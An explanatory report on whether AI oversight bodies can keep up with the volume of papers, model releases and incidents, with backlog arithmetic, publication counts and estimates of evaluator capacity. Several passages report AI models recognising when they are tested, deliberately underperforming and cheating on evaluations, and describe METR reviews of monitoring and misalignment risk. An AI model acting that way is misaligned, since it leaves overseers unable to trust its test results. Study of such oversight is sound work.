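# Can safety researchers, auditors and regulators keep pace with the volume of AI output?

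## What would it mean for oversight to keep pace?

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of AI systems, and of research on them, by people outside the team that built them. Safety researchers study how the systems fail and how to prevent those failures. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, and auditors check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Editors of public databases record the harms AI causes. Regulators enforce the law. Any group that does one of these jobs is an oversight body.

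People who oversee AI have three kinds of material to keep up with: publications, model releases and incidents. Publications go mainly to safety researchers, who read them for new dangers and new ways to make models safer. Many of these papers appear first on arXiv, a server where scientists post work before peer review, and the number posted there keeps growing. Model releases go to evaluators and auditors, who try to find out what a new model can do, preferably before millions of people use it. Incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, go to database editors, who look for reports, decide which ones qualify and write the entries. Regulators learn from papers what the risks are, from evaluations how a particular model behaves, and from incident records which harms happen in practice. Unlike the others, they can also order a company to change something.

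Many people doubt that safety researchers, auditors and regulators can keep up. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 scientists, calls the methods for evaluating AI underdeveloped and the institutions that could assess it independently "embryonic". But the phrase "keeping up" is vague. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, complained that people who accuse the law of falling behind usually do so "in the absence of any meaningful definition" of what keeping up would be. The same complaint applies to AI oversight, where the phrase can mean at least three things.

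Keeping pace can mean that someone examines every item of AI output, every important item, or the important items early enough to act on them.

An oversight body can manage one of these and fail at another. If the editors of an incident database enter every report they receive, but a year late, their record is complete and useful to historians, but it can't be used to warn anyone in time. If a small group of safety researchers reads only two papers in a hundred, but picks the right two and reads them within a week, it has still done what most people would want from it. An evaluator who publishes a careful test three months after a model's release is a harder case. Three months is soon enough if the harm builds up slowly, but far too late if criminals can misuse the model on its first day.

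The three streams also call for different levels of coverage. Not every AI paper needs to be read, but an editor who wants to know whether some harm is becoming more common needs all the incidents, or at least a fair sample of them. A record of only the most newsworthy incidents would mostly track changes in news coverage.

### The backlog rule

A body's capacity is the number of items it can examine properly in a given time. Its backlog is the stock of items that have arrived and that nobody has yet examined. The two are connected by simple bookkeeping:

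new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − capacity

The backlog cannot fall below zero, since nobody can examine an item before it arrives.

An oversight body that receives 100 items a month and can examine 100 has no backlog. If arrivals double over two years, rising by about 2.9% every month, while the staff stays the same, the body falls behind by three items in the first month, which hardly anyone would notice. The backlog is about 65 items after six months, 255 after a year and 595 after a year and a half. By the end of the second year it is about 1,100 items, or eleven months' work, with nearly half of it added in the last six months.

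If the staff take items in order of arrival, anything that comes in at that point waits eleven months. The body still examines everything eventually, but too late to be of use for anything urgent.

If arrivals keep doubling every two years, doubling the staff delays the backlog by only two years. If the managers see the growth coming and double the staff at the outset, the body can handle 200 items a month and has no backlog for the first two years. Then arrivals pass 200 a month, and two years later the body is about 2,200 items behind. That is again eleven months' work, now for twice as many people.

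Hiring helps less if it starts after the problem has become visible. If the original body waits until the end of the second year and then triples its staff, so that it can handle 300 items a month, the backlog falls from about 1,100 to about 410 over fourteen months. It then grows again because arrivals exceed the new capacity. A backlog stays level only if capacity grows as fast as arrivals, which in this example means 41% a year.

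This simple calculation assumes that growth continues. If arrivals levelled off at 200 a month, the body that doubled its staff at the start would never fall behind. Real items also vary widely in how long they take to review. The rule still shows that staff size alone is a poor guide to whether a body can keep pace, and that the growth rate of arrivals matters more.

### Triage

An oversight body that cannot examine everything usually relies on triage, in which a person or software quickly sorts the items to decide which deserve full examination. The term comes from emergency medicine, as do some of the measures of whether the sorting works.

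Recall, called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of relevant items that the sorting method finds. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that the method sets aside. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant.

A method that flags everything has perfect recall but is worthless, because its specificity is zero and it saves no work. Low recall hurts the people affected by dangers that reviewers never read about, while low precision wastes the reviewers' time. Precision also depends on how rare the relevant items are. If only a few papers in ten thousand matter, a method can correctly discard the great majority of the rest and still flag mostly false alarms.

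Oversight bodies need recall more than any other figure and have the most trouble getting it. To learn what a method missed, someone has to review the outputs it set aside, which is the work that sorting was meant to avoid, so in practice people check a sample.

The backlog rule also applies to triage. A method that flags one item in ten cuts the load tenfold, but if arrivals keep doubling every two years and the flagged share stays the same, the number of flagged items also doubles every two years. A body that was just keeping up before could therefore keep up for another six to seven years. Doubling the staff would add only two years, so triage is much better, provided that its recall is high enough. Recall doesn't measure whether anyone read the flagged items in time.

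### The pacing problem

Long before there were AI models to evaluate, scholars of technology worried that efforts to control a technology would come too late. David Collingridge made the classic statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Collingridge writes that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

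*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

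Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better would fail, so he advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling point out that he also wanted societies to keep several technical options open, for instance by building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

Croy objects that if prediction is really impossible, the advice to stay flexible gives no guidance in a particular case. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have priced the monitoring of air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any. But Croy argues that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The consequences of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. This seems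 right, so an oversight body that reads the research well and tests models early can make early action less of a guess, even though it will not foresee everything.

The United Nations panel describes much the same problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make large decisions, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make them.

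The "pacing problem" is a related worry that institutions fall behind emerging technologies. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected arguments for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that legislators write laws as if nothing will change. The US Congress, for example, tied a set of air quality duties to the ozone standard of the day, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard periodically. When the agency changed the standard, the duties no longer made sense. Marchant also argues that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower just as science has sped up.

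*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. It is better to keep the two separate, as *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) does when it describes slow legal institutions as compounding the dilemma. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what law to pass.

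Bennett Moses argues that the law has little catching up to do for most inventions, because all conduct is already subject to it. Bennett Moses gives the example of murder, which is the same crime whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Similarly, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that data protection law has no specific rules for security cameras but applies to them whenever they record personal data. If duties are general enough, legislators need not track every product.

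Bennett Moses acknowledges limits to this. A new technology can expose an ambiguity that nobody had noticed, as when surrogacy and in vitro fertilisation led to court disputes over the meaning of "motherhood". It can also remove the reason for a rule. The old doctrine that a landowner owns the air up to the heavens did no harm until balloonists began to cross other people's fields. Some old wording does not fit new technology. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel. Deliberately general drafting does not always prevent these problems. The drafters of the US Copyright Act of 1976 tried to make it neutral between technologies, but according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), home video recorders and digital streaming still led to disputes that they had not foreseen.

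The more serious difficulty for AI oversight is who does the work. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare broad principles (AI systems should be safe and secure) with specific rules (developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a stated protocol). Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Schuett and colleagues favour starting with principles, but only if regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and if governments urgently build up regulatory capacity. A general duty means the legislature doesn't have to track every product, but it leaves much of that work to the enforcer, who has to judge whether each model, with its particular safeguards, is safe enough. The backlog rule applies to these judgements too, because they take up the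 enforcer's capacity.

General duties also differ from old laws that a government stretches to cover something new. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, call the accumulation of such stretched laws "regulatory debt". In one of their examples, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. Their case against stretching old laws is strong, but it does not apply to duties that legislators deliberately wrote broadly.

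### Volume, speed, difficulty and secrecy

The backlog rule describes what happens when there are too many items for the people available. Oversight can also fail for other reasons, and hiring more people does not fix all of them.

Speed concerns how soon an item has consequences. The United Nations panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that, in one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Lawmaking is slower. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, draws on *New York Times* reporting to recall that the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act about 18 months before ChatGPT appeared, with things like facial recognition in mind. A larger staff can shorten a queue, but not an examination that needs time to pass, such as a study of whether a year of talking to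 a chatbot harms people.

Difficulty depends on whether anyone knows how to examine the item properly. The United Nations panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes a warning from Anthropic's filing to go public that the company "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves, so Anthropic is acknowledging that this could happen, not announcing a plan to do it. Still, the warning comes from a developer with far better access to its models than any outsider has. Under the backlog rule, difficulty reduces capacity. If a proper test of each model takes twice as long as it used to, the same staff can do half as many, and a backlog grows even though arrivals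 have not changed. Where no reliable test exists, capacity for that kind of item is zero however many people the body employs.

Secrecy keeps the item, or the facts needed to judge it, from the examiner. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much large AI developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year, and that the most capable models often disclose the least. UN News (2026) adds that the companies that build the technology carry out many of the safety assessments. Secrecy is easy to miss in a count of backlogs, because an incident that a company never reports doesn't add to the database editor's queue. Hiring more editors would not reveal these incidents, but a duty to report them might, if someone had the power to enforce it.

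## How fast is AI research growing, and who can read it?

Researchers published about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The number grew by just under 9% a year on average, but by only 6.3% in 2024. Submissions to arXiv grew faster, by about 40% a year, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026).

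How many readers to plan for depends heavily on which growth rate is used. The literature doubles in more than eleven years at 6.3% a year, but in two years at arXiv's rate.

The gap exists mainly because the two counts cover different years. Stanford HAI's series stops in 2024, just as arXiv's surge began. Boboris reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. Between then and September 2024, submissions grew by a little under 10% a year, close to Stanford HAI's long-run average. So the two series roughly agree up to 2024, but anyone who uses the 6.3% to estimate the load in 2026 will badly underestimate it. Boboris attributes part of the surge to AI tools, which make some parts of research faster and easier. Before those tools, there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write.

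The counts also cover different fields. arXiv's total includes papers in physics, mathematics and many other subjects. The AI part has probably grown faster than the rest. In a blog post criticising arXiv's new limits on submissions, Avasthi (2026) says arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the same two years. Some of that growth may come from authors who now choose the AI label for work they would once have filed elsewhere.

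The counts include papers at different stages of publication. arXiv counts a paper when it arrives, often months before a journal or conference publishes it. Stanford HAI uses software to identify AI papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, from details such as their titles and abstracts. It counts only English-language work in computer science. Nearly half of its 2024 total were journal articles, roughly a quarter were conference papers, and roughly a quarter were preprints.

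Totals vary even among catalogues. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts English-language AI articles in its own collection. It lists 459,932 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author in China and puts them at 25% of the world total. That implies about 1.84 million articles worldwide, an average of 307,000 a year, which is more than Stanford HAI finds even for 2024.

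Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the systems that most worry safety researchers, and research on them has grown much faster than AI research as a whole. The number of articles about them grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, or about 58% a year, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

### How much of it concerns safety?

The answer depends on what counts as safety research. ETO deliberately defines it broadly, as research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, on explaining a model's decisions, on coping with noisy data and on whether a model is aligned with human values, but excludes most research on privacy. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier to apply the definition to the whole collection.

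ETO lists 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with a US author, or 21% of all safety articles. That implies a total of about 56,000, or 3% of all AI research. ETO's earlier update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reported about 45,000 articles and 2% for 2018 to 2023. ETO warns that its classifier sometimes flags irrelevant articles, so the rise from 2% to 3% could be partly noise or a change in the underlying data.

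Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, uses a much narrower definition, counting a paper as safety research only if its main subject is aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of human control. Discrimination and privacy go under ethics, and ordinary reliability has its own category. Silva used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, and the second removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

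To check the method, Silva had a second language model classify samples of the same papers. The two models agreed closely on which papers to keep in the first pass, but only moderately on whether safety was a real aim of the paper, with a kappa of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the study's authors then settled 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original model in 96. Errors on that scale could shift the 6.4% somewhat, but they can't explain a thirteenfold rise. A separate count by a similar method put the share at about 8% for two of these conferences in 2026.

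The narrow definition gives the larger share because Silva looks only at leading conferences, while ETO's total includes a lot of applied work. Nearly 200,000 of ETO's AI articles, about one in ten, are about medicine.

For people who test and regulate AI, Silva's breakdown by topic is more useful than the total. Nearly three quarters of the 2,182 safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers in six years deal with deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods for controlling a model that may be untrustworthy, and only 13 more are about auditing and outside evaluation. Much safety work never goes to a conference and appears only as a preprint, a report or a blog post, so the real numbers are higher.

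### Papers per researcher

In September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These rough estimates come from adding up the staff of 115 organisations. They leave out many academics who work on safety but don't call their group a safety group, and at least one university group had nearly twice as many technical staff as the list showed. The estimates also include people at broad research centres who spend most of their time on other questions, but this overcount is probably smaller than the undercount.

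Suppose that 600 researchers divide the literature so that each paper has exactly one reader, and that reading a paper well enough to judge it takes two hours. ETO's figures for the broad safety literature combine six years, so estimating the 2024 total requires another assumption. ETO's earlier update reported growth of 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year. If that rate held from 2019 to 2024, about 17,000 of the 56,000 articles would date from 2024.

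| Literature | Papers a week | Papers a week for each of 600 readers | Hours a week for one person to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI publications, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 4,960 | 8.3 | 9,900 |
| Safety, broad definition, 2024 (estimated from ETO) | 330 | 0.5 | 650 |
| Safety, narrow definition, ten conferences, 2025 (Silva) | 25 | 0.04 | 50 |

The reading load is lighter than it looks from the raw counts. If the researchers divided the broad safety literature among themselves, each would need about an hour a week, or two hours if every paper had two readers. Covering all AI research would take each of them more than sixteen hours a week, leaving little time to do any research.

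But nobody divides up the literature in this way. Researchers read what bears on their own projects, so hundreds read the same famous paper and perhaps none reads an obscure one with an important result. One researcher can't follow the whole field, because even the papers that meet the narrow definition would fill a fifty-hour week. Following a single specialty is realistic. Interpretability makes up about a third of Silva's safety papers, or roughly nine a week at the 2025 volume, and a specialist could skim most of those and read a few closely. Specialists then know less about each other's work, and an evaluator who needs results from several specialties has to rely on other people to point them out.

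The number of technical safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. If the broad safety literature keeps growing by 33% a year, the number of papers per researcher will rise by about 10% a year and double in seven or eight years. If the literature grows at arXiv's recent rate of 40%, that number will double in less than five years. Either way, the load on each researcher grows slowly, and much more slowly than the backlog of a body whose staff doesn't grow.

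Two things could ease the shortage of readers. First, most people who write safety papers don't work for the organisations in the staff count. Of about 950 safety papers from two large conferences in 2026, only 150 or so had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The other authors also read papers, even if they work on safety only part of the time. Second, training programmes are expanding quickly. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are due to complete safety research fellowships in 2026, which is more than the number who worked in the field full-time a year earlier. Many of them are beginners, though, and experienced researchers who can supervise them are scarce. Beginners can summarise a paper, but it usually takes someone who has run similar experiments to see that its main experiment doesn't support its conclusion.

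### Moderators and peer reviewers

Before a safety researcher sees a new paper, someone else has usually looked at it. Moderators at preprint servers check whether a paper is suitable to post, and peer reviewers at conferences and journals judge its quality. These first readers can't ignore a paper, because their job is to filter papers for everyone else.

In 2025 arXiv had about 240 volunteer moderators and sent them about 20% of submissions for a closer look. At September 2026's volume, that would be about 34 papers a month for each moderator, compared with 17 at the volume of two years earlier. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different years. The load is lighter if arXiv has recruited more moderators since 2025. If AI-written papers are harder to judge from a quick look and staff now send on 30% of submissions, each moderator gets about 50 a month.

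Thirty-four papers a month is one or two every working day, and the moderators are volunteers with other jobs. Moderation is much quicker than peer review, so this may be manageable when the papers are clear-cut. But the September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to Boboris, or more than one for every five submissions. arXiv says its moderators are struggling to keep up (Gault, 2026).

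Smaller servers have faced the same pressure. SocArXiv, which hosts social science preprints, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. During the pause, authors had to find somewhere else to post papers that tested AI models, including any that an evaluator might have wanted to read.

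The large machine-learning conferences receive a similarly overwhelming number of submissions, though they have far more reviewers. ICML received 24,661 submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 6,552 (ICML, 2026). ICLR received 19,809 and accepted 5,343, according to the *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that its submissions grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, which works out to about 18% a year. Adding the three conferences' figures together would overstate the number of new papers, because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. But reviewing a resubmitted paper is nearly as much work as reviewing a new one.

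NeurIPS (2025) lists 21,921 technical reviewers for the 2025 meeting, slightly more than one per submission. If every paper gets four reviews, each reviewer has about four papers to read, which sounds manageable. The 1,985 area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, had about eleven papers each, and the 240 senior area chairs had about ninety each.

On paper, the conferences find enough reviewers, but there are doubts about how good those reviewers are. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su write that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown "much more slowly" than submissions. Both help oversee research integrity at ICML, so they see the problem first-hand, but they are also arguing for a new policy.

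A conference has to decide on every paper by a fixed date, so having too many submissions doesn't create a growing backlog. Instead, the organisers can recruit less experienced reviewers, or the reviewers can spend less time on each paper, and either makes the reviews worse. This makes an overloaded conference harder to recognise than an overloaded incident database, where anyone can count the entries still waiting. Safety researchers with no time to check a paper's methods may trust it because a good conference accepted it, but acceptance is weaker evidence of quality if the reviewer was in a hurry.

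### Fabricated references

References that don't exist are one sign that papers are getting past their first readers unchecked. Language models sometimes invent references with a plausible title, journal and list of authors, and a writer who doesn't look them up may leave them in the final paper.

A study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers found invented references in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and in 1 in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold rise in about three years. The large sample matters because, at the 2023 rate, a few thousand papers might contain only one case or none. The comparison between years is also more reliable than a single rate. A garbled title or a missing catalogue entry can make a real reference look invented, but such errors should turn up in every year and are unlikely to have become ten times as common.

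The study is limited evidence about AI oversight because it covers biomedicine, and AI researchers may use language models more or check their references better. An invented reference shows that no author, reviewer or editor looked it up before the paper came out. It doesn't prove that the results are invented, because an author can run an honest experiment and then let a chatbot write the literature review.

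The problem is slow to catch by hand partly because it is still rare, affecting 1 in 277 papers. If a typical paper has 40 references, a reviewer would have to look up about 11,000 references to find one affected paper. Software can do much of this checking. But a real reference may still not support the claim attached to it, and finding that out takes a reader who knows the subject.

### Can most of the extra papers be ignored?

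A sceptic might argue that none of this matters much because most of the additional papers aren't worth reading. There is good evidence for part of this. Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, describes AI as "turbocharging low-quality output". ICML's programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. A researcher who reads only one of six such papers misses very little.

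Two or three people working full time for a year could also skim the titles and abstracts of all 258,000 AI papers from 2024. At one minute per paper, that takes 4,300 hours. A field with more than a thousand full-time staff could spare that many people.

The sceptic's conclusion still doesn't follow, because the number of papers worth reading can grow even if most of the new ones are poor. Suppose 100 papers arrive each month and 20 are worth reading. If the volume doubles and only one in ten of the additional papers is any good, there are now 30 worth reading, and the load has grown by half. One in ten may also be too pessimistic. Avasthi argues that AI tools let scientists go from a question to a result in days instead of months, and that the work is still science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. Where that is true, more papers mean more findings.

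Relevant papers are also hard to find when they are rare. The 28 papers on deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks and control in Silva's collection make up about 1 in 2,500 of its papers. A screener who discards 99% of the irrelevant papers would still flag almost 700 of them, so even if the screener also caught all 28, only about 4% of the flagged papers would be relevant. A small team can tolerate 700 false alarms over six years. Missing three of the 28 would be worse, because those three might be most of what the conferences published on one danger.

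Some papers relevant to safety aren't labelled as safety. Silva describes several that found that measures meant to make models safer, such as filters for toxic language and alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics, so a safety researcher who follows only papers labelled as safety would have missed them. Silva's own definitions put most work on bias in the ethics category, which accounts for part of the split between safety and ethics, so Silva also checked how the abstracts described the harm, regardless of category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety.

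The usual shortcuts for deciding which papers to skip also have weaknesses. A conference rejection tells readers less when the reviewers are overstretched. Citations are a better guide to what other researchers found useful, and by ETO's earlier count the average safety article had 28, against 16 for AI articles in general. But citations take months or years to build up, too late for an evaluator testing a new model.

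## How many models are released, and how many can be tested independently?

Stanford HAI reports two counts of the new AI models that developers released in 2025, 95 and about 1.2 million. The smaller count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute whose staff hand-pick "notable" models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or drew many citations. The larger is the number of models that people uploaded to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can post a model for others to download.

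Epoch AI's list of notable models has 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The 2025 figure will probably rise, because Epoch AI's staff add older models as they find them and Stanford HAI took its snapshot in February 2026. The safest reading is that the number of notable models has stopped growing. Meanwhile, uploads to Hugging Face nearly doubled each year, from about 321,000 in 2023 to 1.18 million in 2025.

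An evaluator can ignore most of those uploads, because many are adapted or compressed copies of other developers' models and few people use them. In the download data that Stanford HAI uses, the 200 most popular models each week account for about half of all downloads. The remaining downloads are harder to dismiss, because someone who wants a model without safeguards may well find one among the obscure copies.

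Four companies made just over half of the notable models of 2025: OpenAI made 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. On average, OpenAI produced one every 19 days, Google one a month and Anthropic one about every seven weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026, and it then released Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 after mid-July. If an outside test of Mythos 5 had taken three months, Opus 5 could have been released before the results were ready.

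Release counts also leave out models that companies keep for internal use. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's most capable model on 15 July 2026 was "Model 2", which only its own staff used and which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Evaluators who test only released models can't test such a model, though the company's engineers may already rely on it.

### Who tests models, and how?

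The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that evaluate AI models. METR is a nonprofit best known for measuring how much work models can do on their own, and Apollo Research specialises in studying models that deceive people. Commercial firms have started to evaluate models too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, along with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

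METR's output gives some idea of what one organisation can do. METR (2025) reports that its staff ran capability tests on four models in autumn 2025, in addition to their larger projects. If that quarter was typical, METR tests about 16 models a year. In October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

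The work can be expensive. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post sharply critical of METR, cites the organisation's advertisement for a cyberforensics specialist at a salary of $402,048 to $578,583. METR also used about $400,000 in donated OpenAI credits to run AI models in a single investigation.

METR's test of Mythos 5 shows how limited testing before release can be, and METR (2026) calls it preliminary. The evaluators used the model through an API, as customers' software does, and ran it on 38 of their hardest software tasks and a more open-ended research task. Anthropic also gave them a little information about the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several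 weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

A fuller check also uses other kinds of evidence. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately doing badly. The review helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. METR then asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to reveal whether the results might be misleading (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

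The steps of an outside evaluation draw on different resources:

| Step | People | Computing power | Developer's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on access, secrecy and publication | Some | None | Essential |
| Choose or build the tests | Much of the expert work | Some | Useful |
| Run the model | Few | Usually the largest share | Essential before release |
| Check the results for cheating, faulty tests and deliberate failure | Many, unless an AI system does the first reading | Some | Often needed to see the model's full reasoning |
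| Ask about training and internal use | Few | None | Essential |
| Write and publish the findings | Some | None | Depends on the agreement |

An evaluator needs much less help to run a model after its release. Customers can reach 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, and anyone can download many of the others. But a downloaded model doesn't come with a record of how its developer trained it or what went wrong when the developer's staff used it.

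### How many teams would it take?

If one team needs three weeks to examine a model, it can examine about 17 a year, so six teams could examine 95 notable models in a year. With six people per team, the size of METR's group at Anthropic, that would take 36 people, or about 6% of the roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers. Even at $400,000 each, their salaries would total only about $14 million a year.

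Six teams is the minimum, and eight or nine would be safer. Six teams could finish 104 models a year if they never stopped, which leaves almost no spare capacity, and companies don't space out their releases to suit evaluators. If ten notable models arrive in the same three weeks, four have to wait, and tests that are supposed to happen before release can't be delayed for long.

The teams would also need different skills. Someone who can judge whether a model would help a person make a pathogen usually can't judge whether it could hack into a bank. If each model needs three specialist examinations of three weeks each, the minimum rises to about 17 teams, or roughly 100 people.

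Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, argues that the industry relies too heavily on general tests. She points out that researchers test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, and regulators don't judge it safe for everything. West has a good point, since a model that writes reliable marketing copy may still give dangerous medical advice. But testing ten uses of each notable model would require 950 examinations a year. At three weeks each, they would occupy 55 teams, or 330 people, more than half of the technical safety workforce. Tests of single uses could be shorter, though, and hospitals or banks could pay for the ones relevant to their work.

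METR has tried assessing companies instead of individual models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month. In a later progress report, METR (2026) calls regular company-wide assessments more promising than checking each model as it comes out. Assessing four companies every quarter would take 16 assessments a year, however many models they released, and could cover unreleased models too. But each assessment would take much more work than testing a single model, and smaller developers would go unexamined.

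No plausible workforce could examine every upload to Hugging Face. At 17 models per team, 1.18 million uploads would take about 68,000 teams, or 400,000 people. A ten-minute automatic test of every upload would take 197,000 hours, or a year on 23 suitable machines running day and night. The test would catch only simple faults, and people would still have to examine what it flagged. If it flagged one upload in a hundred, examining those nearly 12,000 models would take about 680 teams.

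Testing the notable models would take few enough people that governments or companies could pay them. It is less clear how much those people could find out in three weeks.

### How deep do the checks go?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are a good test, because METR wrote one with little access and another with a great deal. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes, 20 October 2026), examined the company's claim that misalignment was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

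The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

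This is much less reassuring than "METR agrees that the risk is low" would suggest. If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, that reassurance will stop applying as they improve. The risk report also covered Anthropic's models only up to 15 July. The review appeared 14 weeks later, and by then the company had released Opus 5.

For the second review, METR's staff saw a private version of the risk report and extensive other data, and examined the danger that AI would speed up AI research itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Developers set such thresholds so they can prepare before a danger becomes serious, so a disagreement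 over whether a model has crossed one can affect when they prepare.

The public can't check the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Even with deep access, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about the evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

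Reviews like these can still change what a company does. During METR's 2025 pilot, Anthropic revised its report several times and METR revised its review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, then wrote an updated review to account for the changes Anthropic planned. The revisions improved the reports but required METR to review the same report twice.

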